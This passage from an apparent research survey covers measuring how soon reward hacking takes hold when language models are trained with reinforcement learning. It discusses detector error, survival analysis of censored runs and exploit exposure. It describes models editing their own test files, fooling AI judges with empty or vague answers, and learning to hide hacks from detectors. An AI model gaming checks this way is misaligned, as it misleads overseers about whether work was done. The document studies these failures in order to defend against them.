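that is, if it delays hacking by a larger factor than it slows learning. In practice learning isn't linear, so a developer should measure performance at onset directly. Deng and colleagues did so for their selected problem orderings, which nearly doubled the steps to onset but raised accuracy before onset by only 4.7% in relative terms.

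Some researchers already compare models by reward gained instead of by training step. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) selects a new saved version of the model each time the reward has risen by at least 0.05. This puts fast and slow runs on the same scale, although a run that saves few versions skips some reward levels. But the scale is the proxy reward, which exploits raise, so it can't replace a measure of true performance.

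### What the detector misses

All of these measurements depend on recognising an exploit. If a detector catches a share $r$ of exploits and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other responses, then when the true share of exploits is $p$, it flags

$$rp + f(1-p)$$

of all responses. Take a threshold of one half and a detector that catches 90% of exploits with 2% false alarms. It reports onset when the true share reaches 55%. If it catches only 63%, it reports onset at 79%, and if it catches 45%, it never does, even when every response is an exploit. Missed exploits therefore make a constraint look better.

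Detection rates this low are realistic. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested language models on transcripts of coding agents. On a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, the best model scored 63% when it could compare several transcripts and 45% when it judged each one alone. Later detectors do well on simpler material. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, found that the best of six models classified over 93% of responses correctly. But for the four strongest models tested on every source, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long transcripts with tool use than on the other sources. So a constraint could appear to work better on agent tasks only because the hacks there are harder to recognise.

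False alarms cause the opposite error by making onset seem too early. One model that Quan and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 35% of clean responses, so any threshold below 35% would put onset at the first step. Subtracting the starting share, as Lyu and colleagues do, corrects for a steady rate of false alarms, but it fails if the detector flags honest work more often than hacking. In a test of 40 transcripts in *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of hacks and flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs. With those error rates, the share of flagged responses would fall as hacking spread.

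Detectors that agree hacking happened can also disagree about when it began. The CHERRL researchers gave eight automated detectors the records of six runs but not the clean reward. For the run with the three-part format, the detectors' estimates of the onset ranged from step 121 to step 437. Two detectors that checked the model's reasoning at fixed intervals raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

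The problem gets worse when a developer uses time to exploit to choose between training settings, because the measure then becomes another proxy that the developer is optimising. Suppose that under one setting the model starts using an exploit at step 150 and the detector catches it. Under another, the model starts using one at step 100 and the detector misses it. The second run looks clean to the end, so the developer prefers it. If each setting has a 5% chance of leading to a hidden exploit, a comparison of 20 settings has a 64% chance of including at least one such setting, and any such setting will rank at or near the top. This selection favours hidden exploits even if the model isn't trying to evade the detector.

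A run can change in ways that its chosen measures don't cover. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compared training methods by hacking and correctness on training rollouts, and these measures didn't capture a drift in response length.

### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is a correct test that is not used in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, so a program can check exactly whether an answer is correct. The model can also edit the file that tests its solution. A response is a hack if it passes the test in that file but gives a wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues also kept a hidden answer checker, which agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

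Hidden tests require tasks with checkable answers, and a wrong answer that earned reward may be an honest mistake that passed a weak test. Lyu and colleagues therefore also required an exploit to match one of 14 known patterns, but they point out that larger models may find others. A developer could count both the matched exploits and all wrong answers that earned reward. If only the second count rises, the model may have found an exploit outside the 14 patterns.

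Planting a loophole makes it possible to detect a hack without interpreting the model's response. Roth and colleagues put files such as a hidden solution into a simulated file system, and a program records a hack whenever the model opens one. These records are exact for the planted loophole but don't cover any others. The program also records a hack when the model opens the file and then ignores it. And a planted loophole may be easier or harder to find than those the developer overlooked, so the delay measured with it may not apply to them.

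People can check the automatic measures. In the CHERRL study, five of the researchers rated 120 responses from before, around and after the onset in four runs, without knowing the training step or the reward. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the responses, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring points on a three-point scale. This is evidence that people can recognise these shortcuts consistently. But the raters knew which shortcut to look for, so the exercise couldn't reveal an unexpected one. Random checks can also miss rare exploits. If 1% of responses are exploits, a random sample of 120 has a 30% chance of containing none. An audit should therefore concentrate on high-scoring responses that the detector didn't flag.

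Since penalties can teach a model to hide its hacks, a developer shouldn't penalise the model with the same detector that measures the delay.

### What to report

The table lists what a report of time to exploit should state, with Deng and colleagues' usual settings for Qwen3-4B as an example.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | First step at which at least half of rollouts are hacks |
| Unit | Training steps of 256 rollouts each |
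| Detector | Hidden tests, plus a check of any test function that the model writes |
| Loophole | The model can define the function that grades its answer |
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B, before any reinforcement learning |
| Training settings | GRPO, 16 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem, learning rate 0.00007, β = 0.001 |
| Horizon | About 190 steps per run on average |

Lyu and colleagues also used 256 rollouts per step, but with a learning rate of 0.000001 and no KL penalty. Even if both studies reported onset at step 100, the policies would have gone through very different training.

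The horizon matters most when no hacking appears. To test whether easier problems prevented hacking or only delayed it, Wong and colleagues extended the runs on those problems from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates changed little, which suggests that the runs that had shown no hacking by step 400 were not about to start.

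## Estimating the delay from training runs

If hacking takes hold at step 120, the run gives an exact time to exploit. A run that ends at step 400 without hacking gives only a lower limit, since hacking might have taken hold at step 401, at step 4,000 or never. An experiment with a constraint may well produce both kinds of run, and an ordinary average can't combine them. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and the method works for training runs with little change.

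### Survival curves and censored runs

Let $T$ be the step at which a run reaches onset. The survival curve

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

is the probability that a run is still clean after step $t$. It is the security function of Littlewood and colleagues, with training steps in place of effort. The hazard is the chance of onset in the next step for a run that is still clean. Statisticians call a run that ended before onset censored.

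*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) illustrates these ideas with a lung cancer trial in which every patient had radiotherapy and some also had chemotherapy. The cancer returned in 81% of patients who had radiotherapy alone and 69% of those who had both. Clark and colleagues call these percentages potentially misleading because they ignore how long each patient stayed well. The median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both.

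The usual way to estimate the curve is the Kaplan–Meier method, which goes through the onsets in order. If $n_j$ runs are still training and clean just before step $t_j$, and $d_j$ of them reach onset at that step, then

$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

starting from $S = 1$. A censored run counts towards $n_j$ until it ends and then drops out, so it contributes what it can.

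The method assumes that a censored run was as likely to hack later as the runs that continued. This assumption is reasonable if every run stops at a planned step or if a machine fails at random. It is wrong if the developer stops a run because its reward has begun to look suspicious, since the run leaves the data just before an onset would have been recorded. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem in medical trials when patients withdraw because they are getting worse.

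### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. A developer does ten training runs without a constraint and ten with it, and plans to stop each at step 400.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Onset steps | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 110, 120, 130, 150 | 150, 180, 210, 240, 300, 360, and four runs with none |
| Still clean at step 400 | 0% | 40% |
| Median onset | 100 | 300 |
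| Restricted mean, to step 400 | 106 | 304 |
| Average over runs that hacked | 106 | 240 |

The median is the first step by which at least half of the runs have hacked. Here it doesn't depend on when the four clean runs would have hacked, because that would have been after the median. If six of the ten runs had stayed clean, the curve would never have fallen to one half and the median would be unknown.

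The restricted mean is the average number of steps without an exploit, counting at most 400 for each run. For a horizon $\tau$ it is

$$\mu_\tau = E[\min(T, \tau)] = \int_0^\tau S(t)\,dt,$$

the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. The six constrained runs that hacked contribute 1,440 clean steps and the other four contribute 1,600, which makes 3,040 steps, or 304 per run. The constraint therefore added 198 clean steps on average. That difference is the area between the two curves, which is the measure of treatment effect in *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs*.

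Averaging only the runs that hacked gives 240 steps and shrinks the apparent delay to 134, because it excludes the four runs in which the constraint worked best. This error can also rank a stronger constraint below a weaker one. If one run under a stronger constraint hacked at step 150 and the other nine never hacked, this method would give a mean of 150, worse than 240, although the restricted mean would be 375.

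The Kaplan–Meier calculation matters most when runs end at different times. If one of the four clean runs had crashed at step 200, seven runs instead of eight would have remained just before the onset at step 210. The estimated share still clean at step 400 would fall from 40% to 34%, and the restricted mean from 304 to 297. Counting the crashed run as clean for all 400 steps would treat 200 unobserved steps as evidence that the constraint worked.

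With ten runs per arm, the difference of 198 steps is still quite uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 125 to 270. A developer who will train only once may care less about the average than about the risk that hacking starts unusually early, so Deng and colleagues also predict the 20th percentile of onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack. In the invented data, it is 85 without the constraint and 180 with it, but each figure depends on just two runs.

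Medical trials more often report a hazard ratio, the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other. Clark and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 0.16 for the invented data, which would mean the constraint cut the hazard to about a sixth throughout the experiment. The ratio doesn't describe any part of the experiment, because no constrained run hacked before step 150 and no unconstrained run was left for comparison after step 150. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose the restricted mean for trials like this, where the hazard ratio can't be assumed constant.

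The restricted mean also has a weakness, because it depends on the horizon. Stopping the same 20 runs at step 150 would give means of 106 and 150 steps, a difference of only 44. The most useful horizon is the number of steps the developer plans to train for.

### Why a constant hazard is doubtful

The hazard in the unconstrained runs does not appear to be constant. If it were, the developer could estimate it by dividing the number of onsets by the total number of clean steps, however those steps were split between runs. This gives 10/1,060, or about 0.94% per step. At that rate, half of the runs should have hacked by step 73, and the chance of all ten lasting to step 79, as they did, would be less than one in 1,000.

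The invented onsets are deliberately close together because a self-reinforcing process tends to produce onsets at similar times. If exploits start at 0.1% of rollouts and their share doubles every ten steps, they reach 51% at step 90. If onset is defined as exploits reaching half of rollouts, it is then practically impossible at step 40 and practically certain by step 90. Chance mostly affects when the doubling starts, because the policy samples so few exploits at the beginning.

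Real runs show signs of the same process. In each of their main runs, Lyu and colleagues measured how quickly the policy collected rewards for the first exploit to take hold. Averaged over the steps before onset, the rate was 1.2 to 2.6 times its starting value.

A constant hazard is a better approximation for the first sampled exploit, because the policy tries the loophole at about the same rate until training changes its behavior.

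The constant-hazard assumption is most dangerous when a developer uses many short runs instead of long ones. Ten unconstrained runs stopped at step 75 would supply 750 steps with no onsets. Under that assumption, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the mean time to exploit is above 250 steps, although the true mean in the example is 106.

### What clean runs prove

Without assuming anything about the hazard, a developer can still limit the probability that a run hacks before the horizon. If that probability is $p$ and the runs are independent, all $n$ of them stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

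$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten clean runs, this limit is 26%, so a constraint that let one run in four hack could still produce ten clean runs in a row by luck. One clean run rules out only probabilities above 95%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and below 1% takes 299. Deng and colleagues report an average of about 49 GPU-hours for a run of Qwen3-4B, so 59 runs would take roughly 2,900 GPU-hours.

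The limit applies only to the training recipe and number of steps tested. If ten runs show no hacking in 400 steps, hacking could still appear in all ten at step 450.

Each run counts once, however many rollouts it contains. Rollouts in the same run aren't independent tests of whether hacking will take hold, since one rewarded exploit makes later ones more likely. The same formula applies to separate samples from a model that isn't being trained. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting model in their main runs, and calculated that an exploit absent from all of them makes up less than 0.075% of the model's responses. This bound applies only at the start of training, before reinforcement can change how often the exploit appears.

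*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a real case in which training runs did not reach onset within the budget. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and gave each type a grader that was vulnerable to it. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and whether the model got feedback on a first attempt. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all, and no run within the group's budget reached a high rate of hacking.

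These runs are censored, but they don't support a limit like the 26% above, because they used many different recipes instead of repeating one. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable grader's reward and a secure grader's did grow, though about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest but buggy programs that passed weak tests, so it isn't clear how fast hacking was growing.

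Later work showed that the result depended heavily on the setup. In August 2026, EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* by training the 8-billion-parameter model on documents about reward hacking, including almost 3,000 about exploiting these graders. When asked to hack, it succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary model. Reinforcement learning then drove it to near-total exploitation within tens of steps on training sets rich in the exploits it already tended to produce, but exploitation did not rise sharply on sets where those exploits were sparse.

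A very low estimated exploit rate is weak evidence that a training run is safe. EleutherAI reason that a run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks if the exploit rate is many orders of magnitude too low to detect from the number of responses in the run. To estimate such rates, they started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted. At the earliest checkpoints, their estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, which this method rarely samples.

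### Recording clean runs at the final step

Deng and colleagues handle censoring by recording the final step as the onset for any run that doesn't reach onset. This is correct for a restricted mean, since each clean run should count for the full horizon. It also doesn't affect the median if more than half of the runs reached onset. Otherwise, the recorded median is only the length of the run, and the true median may be much later.

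The convention affects how they score SimHack, their simulator, which learns from runs of a small model and predicts when a larger one will start to hack. They tested it on eight recipes with ten real runs each, and its predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they used five of the real runs to predict the median of the other five. The error was 23.5%, which also shows that a median from five runs can be unreliable.

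For one recipe, with a learning rate less than half the usual one, both methods have an error of exactly zero for the median and the 20th percentile. In the other seven recipes, estimates from five real runs missed the median of the other five by between 9% and 45%, so it is very unlikely that all ten runs of this recipe began to hack at the same step. Deng and colleagues don't explain the zeros, but most likely no run reached the threshold, and every real and simulated onset was recorded as the final step.

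If so, the simulator correctly predicted that this recipe would stay below the threshold for the whole run, which is useful. But the zero doesn't measure how accurately it predicts timing, because a simulator that predicted hacking one step after the end would score the same as one that predicted it 10,000 steps later. Excluding this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs, so the simulator is still more accurate by about the same factor.

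The convention can also understate a delay. If a constraint pushes the median time to exploit past the end of training, the recorded delay counts only the time up to that end, so a constraint twice as effective would get the same score.

### Telling delay from prevention

If a constraint only delays hacking, its survival curve eventually falls to zero, but if it prevents hacking in some runs, the curve levels off above zero. The two curves can look identical up to the horizon, so the direct way to distinguish them is to keep training the runs that have not hacked.

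In the worked example, the four clean runs might hack at steps 420, 480, 560 and 700. The constraint would then have delayed hacking in every run without preventing it in any, and the restricted mean to step 800 would be 360. If all four stayed clean to step 800, the restricted mean would be 464 and the curve would stay flat at 40% from step 360.

The 800-step runs by Wong and colleagues were a test of this kind. Hacking rates barely changed after step 400. Six of the ten runs had hacked by then, compared with all ten on hard problems.

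The strength of this evidence depends on the four runs that were clean at step 400. If each had faced the same 60% chance of hacking in the second 400 steps as the group did in the first, all four would have stayed clean only 2.6% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against an unchanged risk, but much weaker evidence against a reduced one. If each run had a 30% chance of hacking, all four would stay clean 24% of the time. Given four clean runs, the 95% upper limit on each run's chance of hacking is 53%.

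Extending a run also tests prevention only if the policy can still change. Wong and colleagues' standard recipe lowers the learning rate over the run along a cosine curve. Extra steps at a very low learning rate would leave the hacking rate flat even if the loophole remained as attractive as before. A developer who extends a run should therefore keep the learning rate high enough for other skills to keep improving, and confirm that they do.

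### When one exploit hides another

An environment may have several loopholes. Once nearly every response uses one exploit, the policy is unlikely to sample another, so researchers can't observe how long the second exploit would have taken. Statisticians call this a competing risk, as when a cancer patient dies of a heart attack and nobody can learn when the cancer would have killed her.

Two of Lyu and colleagues' runs show how much competition between exploits can hide. Both runs used the same AI judge, and both starting models had already learned two exploits: claiming that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the answer, and stating vaguely that theorems proved it. In one run, the first exploit took hold at step 60 and the second at step 70. In the other, the first took hold at step 50, but the second never did and disappeared from the responses, even though it had been more common at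 the start of this run than at the start of the first.

Treating the second exploit as censored in such runs can be misleading. In an invented set of ten runs, exploit A takes over six at step 100, exploit B takes over two at step 120, and two stay clean. If the takeovers by A count as censored, only four runs remain at step 120 and B takes over half of them, so the Kaplan–Meier method puts B's share at 50%. B actually took over 20% of the runs. The 50% estimates how often B would take over if someone closed A's loophole, and it holds only if the runs that A took over were as prone to B as the others.

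A developer can check by closing the loophole and training again. Lyu and colleagues did this in two runs by automatically rejecting the exploit that had taken hold first. A different exploit took over each time, and the first onset came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. An estimate based on a single exploit would have badly overstated the delay gained by closing its loophole.

Training can also collapse before any exploit becomes established. In 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 runs, the policy stopped giving useful answers, often producing short programs that made no attempt at the problem. Under their heaviest graded penalty for suspected hacking, this happened in 40% of runs. Counting these runs as clean to step 400 would credit the penalty with preventing hacking when it had destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Wong and colleagues count a collapse as hacking,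 which avoids that mistake but combines two failures that need different remedies.

Clark and colleagues prefer death from any cause to death from one disease as an endpoint because doctors can't misclassify it. For a developer who wants to know how long a run stays usable, the onset of any exploit has a similar advantage. The developer doesn't have to decide which loophole was responsible, and no exploit can censor another.

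## What determines how soon an exploit takes hold

Survival curves show how long runs stay clean, but not why some last longer than others. The delay before an exploit takes hold consists of discovery, which lasts until the policy first samples an exploit that earns reward, and amplification, during which training makes such exploits common. Some changes to a training recipe mainly affect one part, so a developer who wants a longer delay needs to know which part takes longer.

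### Discovery

Suppose every rollout has the same probability $p$ of being an exploit, and each step samples $N$ rollouts. The chance that no exploit has appeared by step $t$ is

$$(1-p)^{Nt} \approx e^{-pNt},$$

and the mean wait for the first one is about $1/(pN)$ steps. With $p = 0.00001$ and 256 rollouts per step, the mean wait is about 391 steps. With 1,024 rollouts per step, it is about 98.

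The wait in an individual run can be far from the mean. At 256 rollouts per step, 5% of runs sample the exploit within 20 steps, and another 5% still haven't sampled it after 1,170. If the grader accepts only a share $a$ of exploits, the mean wait for a rewarded one rises to $1/(paN)$ steps.

In the Qwen3-4B runs, attempts to hack appeared about every four steps from the start, but hacking took hold only after 80 to 100 steps. Amplification accounted for nearly all of that time. Discovery would take longer than amplification only for a much rarer exploit, such as one with a probability of 0.00001.

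The formula also assumes that $p$ stays constant until the first exploit, but training on one reward can change how often the policy does unrelated things. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and was rewarded for using a word that the prompt didn't mention. When the word was "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "river" rose by 10, although the reward didn't depend on either word. Ordinary training could make an undiscovered exploit more or less likely in the same way.

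### Amplification

How much longer a rare exploit takes than a common one depends on how its share of responses grows. Suppose that each reward raises the logarithm of the exploit's probability by a fixed amount $c$. The policy collects $Nap$ rewards per step, so

$$\frac{d \ln p}{dt} = cNap,$$

and growth from $p_0$ to $p_1$ takes

$$t = \frac{1}{cNa}\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p_1}\right)$$

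steps. When $p_0$ is much smaller than $p_1$, an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. If the exploit's share instead doubled at regular intervals, starting ten times rarer would add only 3.3 doublings, or 33 steps at ten steps per doubling.

In a small test using the forest stories, Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps with batches of 128, rewarding a different word in each run.

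| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" but took hold only seven steps sooner, which is closer to regular doubling than to the inverse rule. The results for rare words are harder to interpret. All six starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.87%.

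Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, and that rare ones just take longer. With a fixed budget, though, a rare enough exploit may never appear. An exploit with a probability of 0.00001 would appear in only 12% of runs of this length and batch size.

### Which exploit takes hold first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the starting rate of rewards predicts which exploit takes hold first. They call this rate a pattern's exposure, and calculate it as

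$$x = Np_0a,$$

where $p_0$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern and $a$ is how often the judge accepts it. They measured $p_0$ from 4,000 responses, and $a$ by submitting each pattern to the judge as the answer to 471 problems.

One run shows why both factors matter. The policy claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. It vaguely cited theorems in 0.59% of responses, and the judge accepted 90% of these citations. With 256 rollouts per step, the exposure was 3.33 rewards per step for the algorithm claims and 1.35 for the theorem citations. The algorithm claims took hold at step 60, while the theorem citations never did, although the judge accepted a larger share of them.

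The 36 main runs covered seven judges and 14 patterns. The untrained policy almost never produced any of the patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so in 33 of the runs Lyu and colleagues seeded them by first fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages among the patterns so that the ones the policy produced most often weren't simply the ones the judges accepted most often.

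In all 12 runs where exploitation took hold, the pattern with the highest exposure came first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in six of those runs, and the policy's starting rate alone in two. A judge's overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of exploitation. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older model. On hard problems, policies exploited the newer judge in all three runs and the older model in one of three.

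Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. For the first pattern to take hold in each run, the fitted onset was

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}},$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. This is close to what the rule of a fixed increase per reward predicts. Under that rule, a pattern that grows from 2% to 7% of responses collects rewards at 1.75 times its starting rate on average, which is within the range that Lyu and colleagues measured. But the total number of rewards before onset varied more than threefold, so the increase per reward was only roughly constant.

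In a survival model, each one-unit increase in log exposure multiplied the hazard by 10.5 (95% interval 5.1 to 58.8), so doubling the exposure made onset in the next step about five times as likely. If the hazard were constant within a run, halving the wait would correspond to only a doubling of the hazard. The larger increase is expected if the hazard rises as rewards accumulate.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. This could be a real threshold, but a 300-step run is too short to tell a threshold from a long delay. The fit predicts onset at about step 574 for an exposure of 0.5. For the untrained policy, whose exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted everything, it predicts onset beyond step 10,000, far outside the range anyone has tested.

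Seeding therefore made the experiment possible, but it limits how far the results apply to exploits that arise naturally. Six further runs came closer to natural conditions by seeding only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The pattern with the higher exposure prevailed in all six, but it took hold earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. All the runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy with no KL penalty, so the formula may not hold when a penalty is applied.

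Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first takeover. In one of the two-pattern runs, "{" took hold at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, but by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%. Once most responses to a problem use the same exploit, another exploit scores above average only if the judge accepts it more often.

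### Competition with honest answers

Honest answers earn reward too, and GRPO reinforces an exploit only if it does better than the group average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses to a problem and a share $a$ of those that use a given exploit, the exploit's average score is roughly

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

An exploit that the judge accepts half the time would score +0.75 on average on a hard problem where the judge accepts 20% of all responses. On an easy problem where the judge accepts 64%, the same exploit would score −0.29, so training would suppress it.

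In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The starting policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Early in training, an accepted exploit scored 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. On easy problems, some patterns stayed rare even at exposures as high as 9.4, nearly five times the lowest exposure that led to exploitation on hard problems.

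Part of this gap comes from GRPO dividing by the standard deviation, but without that step an accepted exploit would still score about twice as much on hard problems. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. Lyu and colleagues cite similar evidence from coding. In CATCH, a test environment that Shouli Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, how soon hacking began depended on how inclined the model was to hack at the start and how hard it was to earn reward.

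An exploit can take hold early even when the task is easy. Prime Intellect gave its small model writing tasks with several explicit requirements and a hidden reward for the word "silver". When the model had to meet every requirement, which it almost never did, half of its responses contained the word by step 38. When it had to meet only the easiest requirement, which it always did, they reached that level by step 47. With seven requirements and partial credit, which let the model improve gradually, they reached it by step 77. Prime Intellect reports only one time for each setting, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

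These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues because the exploits earn reward in different ways. An empty answer that fools a judge replaces an honest answer and earns no more than a correct one, so it gains little where correct answers are common. The word "silver" adds a bonus to whatever the honest work earned. Once every response meets the requirements, their rewards differ only by this bonus, so training reinforces only the use of "silver".

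Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived when hacks gain on correct answers. They assumed a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If $A$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $s$ is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = A(1-A)\,(\ell + s\,d^2).$$

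The term $\ell$ is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and it can be negative. The term $d^2$ measures how much the parameter changes needed to promote hacks differ from those needed to promote correct answers. Because $s$ multiplies $d^2$, hacks can spread faster as they become more common.

The initial share of hacks among accepted responses can determine whether hacking takes over, as well as how soon. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved throughout when this share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

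Exploits of ordinary flaws in a test suite may never spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training three model families against tests that sometimes passed wrong programs. Those programs didn't become more common in any family, even when training ran twice as long. This agrees with a model by Rad and colleagues, in which wrong answers spread only if the verifier accepts them more often than right ones.

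The judges that Lyu and colleagues studied were at least 93% accurate on ordinary answers, so they would pass that test on average, yet policies still exploited most of these judges. An average over all wrong answers doesn't show the few kinds of wrong answer that a judge usually accepts. Bugs that happen to pass a weak test probably differ from one problem to the next, so training has no single trick to reinforce.

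### How hacking spreads between problems

A reward on one problem can also change how the policy answers others, and Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, around this effect. It replaces the language model with a table of the probabilities that a rollout on each training problem is correct, a hack or something else. For the main coding environment, they estimated these probabilities before training from 1,024 answers per problem.

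Each simulated step takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws rollouts from the table. It scores each rollout against the others on the same problem, as GRPO does. It then updates the whole table, including problems that were not in the batch. For problem $i$ and behaviour $k$ (correct or hack), the table keeps an offset $\Delta_{ik}$ from the starting log-odds. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

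$$\Delta_{ik} \leftarrow \Delta_{ik} + \eta\,(A_{ik}\Delta_{ik} + b_{ik}),$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate, and $A_{ik}$ and $b_{ik}$ depend on the scored rollouts. The $A_{ik}$ term strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. The $b_{ik}$ term adds new ones, such as a greater tendency to hack this problem after a hack earned reward on another.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then simulated each new recipe 100 times to get a distribution of onsets. The simulator predicted the median onset to within 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real order. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take.

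In the 325 real runs, using more rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to faster discovery. But with 16 rollouts per problem, attempts already appeared about every four steps, so quadrupling the rollouts would speed up discovery by only about three steps.

Faster amplification is a more likely explanation. In a group of $n$ rollouts, a lone exploit scores $\sqrt{n-1}$ if the others all earn the same reward. The update averages over the group, so this exploit contributes about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that the group contains an exploit is about $np$, so the average push towards hacking is proportional to $p\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the rollouts would roughly double the push in each step.

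The learning rate mostly affects amplification. If onset were inversely proportional to the learning rate, cutting the rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 would delay onset from steps 80–100 to about steps 190–230, close to or past the end of a 200-step run. This fits the earlier indication that runs at the lower rate never reached the threshold.

Hacking also took hold sooner when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest the reason is that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

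The exploit that spreads is not always the one that was most common at the start. In the environment with example tests in the prompt, most of the programs that passed only those tests were at first honest attempts with mistakes. Programs that listed the example answers were much rarer but eventually dominated. According to the simulator, the problem that contributed most to the spread of hacking was one where the model had written a separate fixed answer for each example. A policy can use that trick on any problem, whereas a mistake in one algorithm is of little use on other problems.

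Models also differ in how readily they generalize from the exploits they have learned to new ones. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspect this is why their Qwen models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning.

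### How much the starting rate matters

Lyu and colleagues found a close link between exposure and onset, but Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more before training could take longer to reach onset. Much of the difference comes from what each group varied. If onset takes about $R$ rewards, a policy with exposure $x$ reaches it after roughly $R/x$ steps. Lyu and colleagues used the same policy and training settings, so $R$ varied only about threefold while exposure varied widely. Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the number of rollouts, the order of problems and the size of the model, all of which can change $R$.

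The formula from one set of experiments can't predict onset in another. Qwen3-4B began with an exposure of at most 0.23 rewarded exploits per step. At that exposure, the formula fitted by Lyu and colleagues gives an onset after step 1,200. Hacking took hold by about step 100, even under the much stricter definition of onset used by Deng and colleagues.

The two groups also measured different starting rates. Exposure counts only responses that earn reward, while the initial hacking rate includes failed attempts. A policy that often writes broken test functions could have a high initial hacking rate but low exposure. Even exposure did not determine the outcome by itself on easy problems, so both sets of results indicate that the starting rate is only one of several influences on how soon an exploit takes hold.

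This explanation is incomplete. Deng and colleagues didn't report exposure for the policies they compared, so nobody knows whether exposure would have ranked those policies correctly. Until someone tests this, a developer can use exposure to compare loopholes within one training recipe, but needs trial runs or a simulator to compare recipes.

### Late onset and slow growth

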